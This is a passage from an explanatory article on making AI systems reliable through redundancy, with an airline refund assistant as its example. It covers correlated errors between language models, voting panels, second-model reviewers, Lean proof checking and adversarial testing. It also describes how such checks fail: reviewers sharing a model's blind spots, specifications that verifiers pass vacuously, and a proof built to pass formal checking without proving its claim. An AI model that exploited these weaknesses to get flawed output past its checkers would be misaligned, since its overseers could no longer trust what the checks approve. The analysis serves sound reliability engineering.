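With five versions, the ratio was 0.44. If the versions had failed independently, reliability would have risen to about 0.95, but voting achieved less than half of that gain. The ratio also shows which differences between versions matter.

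| What the five versions have in common or mix | Effectiveness if all the same | Effectiveness if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Groups of five programs from one model had higher absolute reliability (0.94) than mixed groups (0.91), which on its own would suggest the opposite conclusion about models. The single-model groups scored higher because more programs from strong models survived the basic tests, so strong models supplied a disproportionate share of those groups. The effectiveness ratio largely corrects for this by comparing each group with its own members.

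No mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.98 alone, and the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. The tests did not include the largest models available, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would combine.

Programs that fail different tests can still have the same fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected 34 partly correct programs for a problem about which squares of a grid are connected. The programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of them shared one fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged. An engineer who repaired one pattern at a time could spend weeks on a single mistake.

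### When models choose the same wrong answer

When a system compares answers rather than programs, it matters whether the models are wrong in the same way. If nine models give nine different wrong answers, no answer wins the vote and the system can refer the case to a person, but if all nine give the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time; random choice would give 33%. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

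Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. This seems to contradict Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models' sets of failed tests overlapped less. But Kim and colleagues counted how often models chose the same wrong answer from a short list, while Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests a program failed. Strong models may also have mastered the straightforward questions and miss only those with a tempting wrong option.

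Using models from different companies does not ensure that they will fail differently. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

### How many votes a panel is worth

When several models judge an answer, they provide less evidence than one would expect from their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

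The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of votes, which also applies to repeated runs of one model, gives

N_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine votes therefore vary about as much as two independent ones. At this correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Five judges already provide the equivalent of 1.96, so the last four add very little. Asking the judges to reason step by step made this worse by raising the correlation to 0.456.

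The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94% if they had erred independently. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

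Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

### A vote against its best member

A panel of models can score well above its average member and still score below its best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below Gemini and three other models. On average, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

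Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But a buyer who picked one of the 15 models at random would have scored about 0.75 on average, much worse than the vote. The vote also counted Gemini and Command R equally, though Command R scored 0.577, and a buyer with any test results would leave out the weakest models.

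For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote couldn't show which answer was right. Of the five questions that every model missed, at least one was impossible to answer fairly because it referred to a document the models hadn't received.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The share of questions that every model misses limits how accurate voting can be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls this share β. Any method that selects one of the models' own answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, because when every available answer is wrong, it has to select a wrong one.

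Chen measured the ceiling for several kinds of task.

| Task | Models | Questions all got wrong | Ceiling | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, free answers | 67 | 17 of 330 | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | up to 100% | 84.6% |

The perfect ceiling for science is partly due to the multiple-choice format, because with four options and 52 models, at least one is likely to guess right. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options, every model failed the same ten, so the ceiling fell to about 87%. The refund assistant has to work out a sum of money rather than pick from a list, so a multiple-choice test would make its ceiling look too high.

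Correlations between pairs of models can't reveal the ceiling. Suppose two trios of models each answer four yes-or-no questions, with the following errors.

| Question | Wrong in trio 1 | Wrong in trio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | nobody |
| 2 | X | Y and Z |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | X and Y |

In both trios, each model misses two of the four questions and each pair misses one together, exactly as independence predicts. The correlations are all zero, so the formula gives both trios three effective votes. In trio 1, all three models miss one of the questions, which sets the ceiling at 75%, and a majority vote reaches it by getting the other three right. In trio 2, at least one model is right on every question, so the ceiling is 100%, but a majority vote gets only one question right.

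The effective number of votes is therefore a useful warning sign but can't replace a direct count of joint failures. Chen found the same problem in practice. All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics questions, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

The ceiling applies only to systems that select from the models' answers. A system may exceed it by writing an answer that no model gave, using a calculator, or referring the request to a person. A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee a large gain in practice. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, Chen tested four programs that read each question and chose a model to answer it. The best program achieved 9% of the available gain over the best single model, and its margin of error included zero.

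### Testing for common-mode failure

The airline can test for common-mode failure with requests whose correct refunds it already knows. It runs every version on the same requests and records each failure, not just each version's total. Suppose versions E and F each fail on 50 of 1,000 requests. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the number of joint failures to expect under independence as

expected = (failures of E × failures of F) / requests = 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5

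If E and F fail together on 20 requests, that is far more than we would expect by chance, since the standard deviation is about 1.5. The correlation between their errors is about 0.37.

Some of this overlap comes from requests that are hard for any version. To account for this, Nogueira and colleagues tested ordinary inputs and edge cases separately, and found excess overlap in both, with more among the edge cases. The distinction helps an engineer look for causes but makes no difference to the customer, since both versions approve the wrong refund either way. The airline should therefore use a realistic mix of requests to estimate the joint failure rate, and a separate set of hard ones to look for shared faults.

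Counting shared errors requires correct answers, which the airline won't have for live traffic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, partly get around this by using pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true. For a refund, the airline could ask each model separately whether the customer cancelled at least seven days before departure, and whether the customer cancelled less than seven days before. If two models each accept both statements, they must both have accepted the same false one, so the airline can detect the shared error without knowing the right answer.

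After the team corrected for a general tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted in their text answers. It misses consistent errors. Two models with the date fault will both accept "at least seven days" and reject "less than seven days" every time. A clean result is therefore no evidence that shared errors are absent.

### Choosing versions that fail differently

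It is tempting to look for the least correlated versions, but the number of shared errors also depends on how often each version is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues write the joint error rate as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the versions' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula shows what would happen if the airline replaced version F.

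| Replacement for F | Error rate | Correlation with E | Joint errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (keep F) | 5% | 0.37 | 20 |
| Equally good, more different | 5% | 0.27 | 15 |
| Better, no more different | 2.5% | 0.37 | 14 |
| Worse, more different | 8% | 0.27 | 20 |

The last replacement appears to add diversity but prevents no joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they trained simple classifiers to distinguish true from false statements using the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors on false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

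Chen's results also support mixing models of similar quality. Across every possible trio from 15 models of mixed quality, the trio's vote did worse on average than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When Chen matched the models for accuracy on a hard benchmark, a vote of three different models beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. On a mathematics benchmark where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

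Tieman and Markou tested whether engineers could pick a diverse group of models without labelled questions (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program. If two models write similarly, their replies take up less space when compressed together. The team adjusted for the replies' length and characters by repeating the comparison with the contents shuffled.

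They then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with other groups of similar capability. On ten benchmarks, majority voting gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions in the diverse groups and 12.7 in the others. The diverse groups also gave more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6, and the rest of the gap in wrong answers came from questions on which no three models agreed.

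Reducing wrong answers by a tenth is worthwhile if selecting the models takes almost no effort, but most of the shared errors remain. The gain also depends on the voting rule. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. Tieman and Markou suggest that today's models offer little diversity to choose from, possibly because developers use similar data and methods.

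Before comparing models, the airline should list what its versions share, such as the booking database behind the date fault or a policy document with an ambiguous sentence. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two independent specifications and compared them before programming began. The comparison exposed faults that would otherwise have reached every version. The airline could do the same with little effort by having two people write out the refund rules separately and compare them.

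### Whether extra versions are worth paying for

Redundancy clearly falls short of what its formula predicts, but the formula sets a very high standard, and redundancy can still be worth paying for. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Cutting average failures by two thirds is a real benefit, despite the shared circle mistake. Nogueira and colleagues stress the modest gains and advise engineers to test the strongest single model before paying for several. The two positions are compatible, since a vote can improve on an average version without beating the best one.

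The cost of redundancy depends on whether the versions are programs or model calls. Knight and Leveson's students each spent about 48 hours on their programs. Coding agents have removed most of that labor, and ordinary programs cost little to run once written. When a model answers each request afresh, every extra vote adds the cost of another call.

Suppose the airline's assistant gets 3% of its 10,000 monthly requests wrong, and each error costs €20 on average. If running five versions instead of one removed a quarter of these errors, the proportion in Nogueira and colleagues' results, it would save €1,500 a month. It would also require 40,000 extra model calls, so it would pay for itself only if each call cost less than about four cents. If each error cost €400, the break-even price would be 75 cents a call.

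The airline can get more from the same versions by treating disagreement as a reason to stop, as the A310 and the Gothenburg railway did. In the coding-agent experiment, a majority vote let the circle mistake through in about 31% of trios. If any disagreement had sent the case to a person, the mistake would have got through only when all three programs shared it, or in about 5% of trios on the same counts. Even the worst program would have caused referrals on only about 1% of inputs. For refunds, where an occasional delay does much less harm than a wrong payment, two or three good versions and a clerk may well be better than a vote among nine versions.

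## Checking answers by a different method

Voting and N-version programming do the same work several times and compare the results. Another kind of redundancy adds a component that only checks answers. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. For example, a program can confirm in one pass that a list is in alphabetical order, however it was sorted. The checking program also has little in common with the sorting program, so a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other.

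### The recovery block

In 1975, the computer scientist Brian Randell argued that hardware failures were only one source of unreliability and that software faults were becoming more common, according to *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (De Florio and Blondia, 2008). His remedy was the recovery block.

1. Save the current state.
2. Run the main program.
3. Apply an acceptance test to the result.
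4. If the result passes, carry on. If it fails, restore the saved state, run an alternative program and test again. If no alternative passes, report a failure.

The alternative runs only after a rejection, so the scheme needs far less computation than running three programs and taking a vote. But it depends on the acceptance test. For a refund, the test could require that the amount doesn't exceed the fare, that the booking has had no earlier refund, and that the cited rule belongs to the ticket. A wrong refund can meet all three conditions. A test strict enough to determine whether the refund is correct would have to recalculate it, and might then share the assistant's date fault.

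The airline has to apply the test before money moves, because software can restore a database record but can't recall a payment or an email. It should also test the final payment, even if every earlier step has passed its own check. De Florio and Blondia cite a principle from network design, the end-to-end argument of Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984). Even a network that never loses or damages data can't guarantee a correct file transfer, so the programs at both ends still have to confirm that the file arrived intact.

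### What a checker does to the error rate

Suppose the refund assistant gets 5% of its 10,000 monthly requests wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 4% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Held back | 400 | 380 | 780 |
| Released | 100 | 9,120 | 9,220 |

The checker holds back 7.8% of requests, and about 1.1% of the answers it releases are wrong. For an error rate e, a catch rate c and a false rejection rate f, the general formulas are

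held back = ec + (1 − e)f

wrong among released = e(1 − c) / (1 − held back)

The 780 referrals are within the airline's 10% limit, but the 100 wrong answers are twice what it allows. A second checker of the same quality would cut wrong answers to 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. It would also raise referrals to 12.2%, because each checker rejects some good answers.

These figures assume that the checker is equally good at catching every kind of error. Suppose instead that it shares a blind spot with the assistant, so it approves every error of a certain kind and catches 80% of the rest.

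| Share of errors in the blind spot | Held back | Wrong answers released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 100 | 1.1% |
| A quarter | 6.8% | 200 | 2.1% |
| Half | 5.8% | 300 | 3.2% |
| All | 3.8% | 500 | 5.2% |

In the last row, the released answers are slightly worse than they would be with no checker, because the checker removes only good answers. The airline's engineers could easily overlook a blind spot if they measured the catch rate on errors they had made up, so they need to measure it on the assistant's own past mistakes.

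### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and database lookups | Breaches of anything the airline can write down or look up | Errors that no rule covers; faults in the rules or data | Writing the rules and keeping them current |
| Formal proof checker | Gaps in a proof that a program or theorem meets its formal statement | A statement that doesn't express what people meant | Writing the statement and the proof |
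| Second model as reviewer | Some errors in free text and matters of judgement | Errors that the reviewer would also make | An extra model call for each answer; spoiled or delayed good answers |
| Simple trusted controller | Actions that would take the system outside safe limits | Wrong actions within the limits | Cruder service whenever it takes over |

### Rules and lookups

The simplest rules check an answer's format, and passing them proves little. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype whose outputs were all valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. None of them met the project's data contract, the agreed description of what each record must contain. The engineers concluded that the language model was doing work that ordinary software should do. In the new design, Microsoft uses the model only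 to answer narrow questions, such as which section of the document a log entry belongs in. Ordinary code then builds each record from the original log and adds the model's answers. Compliance with the contract rose to 100%, although a compliant record can still have the wrong section.

A lookup also tests the content. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with a model acting as judge and with a method that flags claims on which repeated samples disagree. The table gives the share of false claims each method caught, then the share of its alarms that were correct.

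| Type of claim | Rule-based checker | Model as judge | Disagreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 92%; 51% | 71%; 86% | 85%; 40% |
| Formation energy | 31%; 55% | 53%; 53% | 67%; 36% |
| Crystal space group | 69%; 20% | 38%; 67% | 17%; 17% |

No method was best for every type of claim. The rule-based checker did well on formulas but badly on formation energies, where it had the most trouble extracting the claim from the text. The model raised fewer false alarms on formulas and space groups but missed more errors. Only the rule-based checker could also supply the correct value, so it can be used to correct an answer as well as reject it.

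Exact checks clearly outperform voting when a question has several right answers, because those answers split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) used a program to test candidate answers to questions about cause and effect. When the causal diagram was supplied, this raised accuracy to 56.8%, from 39.8% with voting. In another experiment, on texts that stated the causal links outright, having the model extract the diagram and a program solve the problem gave 92.8% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for checking candidates one by one. This advantage disappeared when the text was written more naturally and the model's readings of it differed.

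The airline can apply the same idea by having the model identify the booking and the reason for cancelling, and having ordinary code work out the deadline and the sum.

### Formal proof checkers

In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language, and a part of the program called the kernel checks every step. Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a successful check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. The method suits AI systems well because the check does not depend on who or what found the proof, and a proof that contains a reasoning mistake does not pass.

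In 2026 AI systems produced more machine-checked proof than any group of human referees could have read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The mathematician who wrote that guide had to borrow a 96-core machine to compile the proof. People can trust the theorem without reading those lines, as long as someone has read its statement.

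Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous.

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) describes a proof deliberately built to pass formal checking without proving the intended claim. That claim was Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction that had to equal zero. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero instead of going negative, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy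 the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. A separate program tested 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 + 3 gave the correct sum for only one of them.

A human expert can usually compare a short statement with its formal version, but this is much harder when the statement rests on new definitions. The formal classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Xena thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because an error somewhere in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

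Sometimes the formal theorem is openly different from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper might well assume so.

A written proof can differ from the formal one even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Their objection doesn't undermine the formal theorem, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but it does mean that the Lean check is not evidence for OpenAI's written proof. They also show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical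 prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and a mathematician can still check a particular statement by reading it.

#### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel may also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so one such bug can undermine every result until someone fixes it. The developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

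An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the kernel had missed, and compares the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura replies that independent checking still works, because this proof needed two different bugs to get past both the kernel and nanoda. De Moura seems to be right about this case, since nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, and an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof.

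De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announced that Lean comes with four extra kernels. Claude, supervised by an engineer, wrote one of them and proved it consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof. Because the compiler could still introduce errors, the developers also had the new kernel translated into another programming language. None of the extra kernels would help with Karazoupis's version of Goldbach.

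#### Verified programs

Proof checkers can test programs too, but the statements they check there differ more from what was intended, because far fewer people read them. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published system that uses a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on a standard set of coding tasks. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no condition on the result, so Dafny had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a definition in the specification.

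Vempaty and colleagues caution that a condition can be meaningful without such a reference. Including the reference doesn't guarantee a meaningful condition either. Their own system requires it, but 11% to 15% of the system's verified programs still failed hidden tests. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

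One remedy is to test the specification itself on answers known to be wrong and see whether it rejects them. The airline should test its refund rule this way, because if the formal rule counts days by UTC, the verifier will certify a program that refunds the customer who cancelled a day late.

### A second model as reviewer

A model can review things that rules and proofs cannot easily cover, such as whether a letter to a customer gives misleading advice. But it may misread the case in the same way as the model that gave the answer, especially if they are the same model. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) studied mathematics problems with a changed condition. In 83% of 41 cases where a wrong solution had misused the new condition, the model's review discussed that condition but still approved the solution.

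How useful an approval is depends on how much more likely the checker is to approve a right answer than a wrong one. In the refund example, the checker approves 96% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4.8. In the study, the ratio for models checking their own work was 1.6 on one set of problems and 1.3 on another. The refund checker's ratio would fall to 1.6 if half of the assistant's errors were in the checker's blind spot. Adding reviewers won't necessarily help, since Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

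Reviewers do the most damage when they can replace an answer. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested a reviewer that knew the specifications of the available tools and chose between the leading candidate plans. The reviewer corrected 90 wrong majority decisions but overturned 175 right ones. Suppose every refund request has two possible answers and the airline reverses the assistant's decision whenever the checker objects. The airline then corrects 400 wrong answers but spoils 380 right ones, so total errors fall only from 500 to 480. If it holds those 780 cases for a clerk instead, the clerk could get all of them right.

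InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, reports similar results from a benchmark of six layers of checks for a language-model pipeline. Voting and self-correction failed to recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks outperformed paid models. The first extraction step limited what the whole pipeline could deliver, so the article advises engineers to fix that step before adding checks, and to use lookups instead of generated text where they can.

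InfoQ also recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy. If yield means the share of all requests that end in a correct released answer, the refund checker raises accuracy among released answers from 95% to 98.9% but lowers yield from 95% to 91.2%.

### A simple controller in reserve

Machines that act continuously can't always stop for a reviewer. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine as long as it stays within safe limits, and a simpler one that engineers understand thoroughly takes over when it is about to leave them. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the switch takes half a second, and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. It needs

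20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 43 metres

to stop, so the simple controller must take over at least 43 metres before an obstacle, even if the complex controller might have steered around it.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement for an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system monitors the boundary, and a conventional guidance system takes control if the AI is about to cross it. Neither needs machine learning, so engineers can test and analyse both by established methods. This gives strong assurance that the aircraft will stay inside the boundary, without assuming that the AI works well.

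Checks of this kind are harder to design for roads, because a guard that relies on the main system's perception can't brake for a pedestrian that system has missed, and one with simple sensors of its own may brake too often. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the backup detects an obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest adding a middle layer that would change lanes early so that the backup doesn't have to brake. Nuclear power stations have a comparable layer between normal control and emergency shutdown, because a shutdown is expensive.

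The airline could set a limit on total refunds per hour. If the assistant were about to exceed it, a simple program would take over, pay only the refunds that can be decided with one lookup in the fare table, and leave the rest for staff. This would stop a runaway loop of payments, but it wouldn't stop the date fault, which causes too few wrong payments to reach the limit.

### After a rejection

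A retry works best when the check identifies what went wrong. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to extract data on solar cells from papers. If the output doesn't fit the required format, the software adds the error messages to the request and tries again, up to three times.

Without such an explanation, a retry helps only with random errors. If all the refund assistant's errors are random, retrying the 780 rejected requests once leaves about 61 for staff. Wrong refunds rise from 100 to 108 because the check misses some of the new wrong answers.

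If the assistant always gets a certain request wrong, retries are harmful. Suppose it words its wrong answer differently each time, and the checker has an independent 20% chance of missing each version. Over one attempt and three retries, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Pan and colleagues list both runaway retries and late escalation among the ways an agent's working loop can fail, and the two tend to occur together. The airline should allow one or two retries and then stop.

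The system can then fall back on a safe default, if there is one. A train can halt, and a signal can turn red. But Ariane 5's guidance units defaulted to shutting down, and that destroyed the rocket. For the airline, "refuse the refund" is a poor default because it wrongs customers who are owed money. The assistant should instead pay nothing yet, record the time of the request so that the customer doesn't miss a deadline, and tell the customer that it hasn't decided.

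A person has to handle most abstentions. At five minutes each, 780 referrals a month take 65 hours, assuming they arrive evenly. If many cases need the fallback at once, they can overwhelm it, as happened to a driverless-car service during a power cut.

People also make mistakes that no rota will prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Kegworth air crash of 1989, in which the left engine failed and the pilots shut down the right one. Smoke in the cabin misled them because they knew an earlier model of the aircraft with different ventilation. Several instruments correctly showed which engine had failed, but the pilots held to their first impression, and 47 people died. A clerk who sees the assistant's proposed refund first may likewise hold to it, so the airline could show the booking and the fare rule before the proposal.

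### How checks go wrong

As an assistant makes fewer errors, a larger share of its checker's alarms are false. At an error rate of 5%, 400 of the 780 alarms are real, or 51%. If the error rate falls to 1%, the same checker raises 476 alarms, of which 80 are real. Clerks who find that five in six alarms are false will start to ignore them, which engineers call alarm fatigue. The airline can watch for this by adding a few refunds it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many the clerks stop. It will also have to make the checker less sensitive, or more accurate, as the assistant improves.

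The opposite danger is that people trust the checker too much. Bloomfield and Rushby write that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. If a screen marks a refund as "checked", the clerk may not ask what the check covered. The builders may also test the assistant less carefully because they expect the checker to catch what they miss.

The checker can also become a single point of failure, since every refund passes through it. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The airline has to decide beforehand whether refunds then stop or go out unchecked. It can tolerate a pause in refunds, but a hospital that runs urgent prescriptions through a checker would have a much harder choice.

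Finally, every check adds more software. De Florio and Blondia warn that mixing the code for handling faults with the code that does the job makes a program more complex, harder to maintain and so more prone to faults. They recommend keeping the two apart. For the airline, that means a small separate program with its own tests, which reads the proposed payment and the booking and can only approve, reject or refer the payment.

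## Searching for inputs that make the system fail

Votes and checkers miss errors that every run repeats and no rule covers. Engineers can't repair such an error until adversarial testing finds an input that triggers it.

### Why random tests seldom reach rare failures

If a failure affects a share p of requests, the probability that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The airline's date fault affects about one request in 200, so 200 random tests would miss it 37% of the time. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, 1,000 random tests would miss it 99% of the time, although some customer would encounter it about once every ten months. The entry tests for the 48 anti-missile programs missed the circle mistake for the same reason. A program that failed on 419 inputs in a million had a 92% chance of passing all 200 tests.

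Rare failures often need several ordinary conditions at once. Suppose a fault occurs only when a customer cancels a ticket for an evening flight from a western airport exactly six days before departure. If one ticket in ten is for such a flight and one cancellation in 20 comes on that day, only one request in 200 combines them. A tester who sets both conditions triggers the fault on every trial.

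Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests in this way, which reliability engineers call accelerated testing. They take three kinds of accelerated testing from Hong and colleagues (2023): running more tasks, using harder or corrupted inputs, and making the operating conditions harsher. Running more tasks, such as a year's requests in one night, helps find errors that are merely infrequent. The other two kinds raise the share of tests that could fail.

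### How the search works

A search has four steps:

1. **Choose the failure.** For the airline, this could be a refund paid after the deadline.
2. **Define what may vary.** The tester might vary the wording, airport, departure time and moment of cancellation, and hold everything else fixed.
3. **Score each trial by how close it came to failing.** For a car, the score could be the smallest gap to another vehicle.
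4. **Use the scores to choose the next trial.** A simple method keeps the worst cases, alters them slightly and tests again.

Doing the second step badly can waste most of the tester's effort. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. When they picked the needle's starting position at random in ordinary space, the robot could reach only 4.8% of the positions. When they described the position by two angles and a depth, and worked out beforehand which combinations were possible, every candidate was usable.

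The fourth step works only if failures are clustered or surrounded by near misses. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes adaptive random testing, which assumes that failing cases form connected regions. With the date fault, the assistant's count of days is either right or wrong by a whole day, so no score rises as the tester gets closer to a failure. Trying the boundaries directly works better.

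Scores for language models are also noisy. Suppose a tester runs 50 messages 20 times each and ranks them by their share of wrong answers. Even if every message has the same 1% error rate, about nine will produce at least one error by chance. The tester should rerun the highest-ranked messages before basing further tests on them.

| Method | What testers need | Typical finds |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | A change whose effect on the answer they can predict | Sensitivity to wording or format; mistakes at boundaries |
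| Fault injection | Control of the link between the system and its tools | Repeated actions; trust in damaged data |
| Gradient-guided changes | The model's internal weights | Tiny image changes that alter a decision |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and an estimate of how likely each disturbance is | Plausible sequences of events that end in a crash |
| A model as tester | An automatic grader and many runs | Many variants of a weakness |
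| Human testers | Time, and people who know the work | New kinds of failure; gaps in the written scenario |

### Metamorphic testing

Testers often don't know the right answer to a new input, but they may know how the answer should change when the input does. Chen, Cheung and Yiu turned this idea into metamorphic testing in 1998. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as

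R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfy the relation R_i, the system's outputs should satisfy the relation R_o. The tester changes a source input to make a follow-up input, runs both, and reports a violation if the outputs don't satisfy R_o. The tester can reuse these relations on any number of inputs without anyone labelling the correct outputs.

Suppose a customer's flight leaves Los Angeles at six in the evening on 14 June. At noon on 7 June, seven days earlier by the local calendar, the customer writes: "I have to cancel my flight. It leaves on 14 June. Please refund my ticket." The airline owes a full refund.

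| Change | Expected result | Result with the date fault |
|---|---|---|
| Put "Please refund my ticket" first | Same decision and sum | Refund both times: no violation |
| Write "14/06" instead of "14 June" | Same decision and sum | Refund both times: no violation |
| Send the message on 8 June, one day past the deadline | The refund becomes a refusal | Refund both times: violation |

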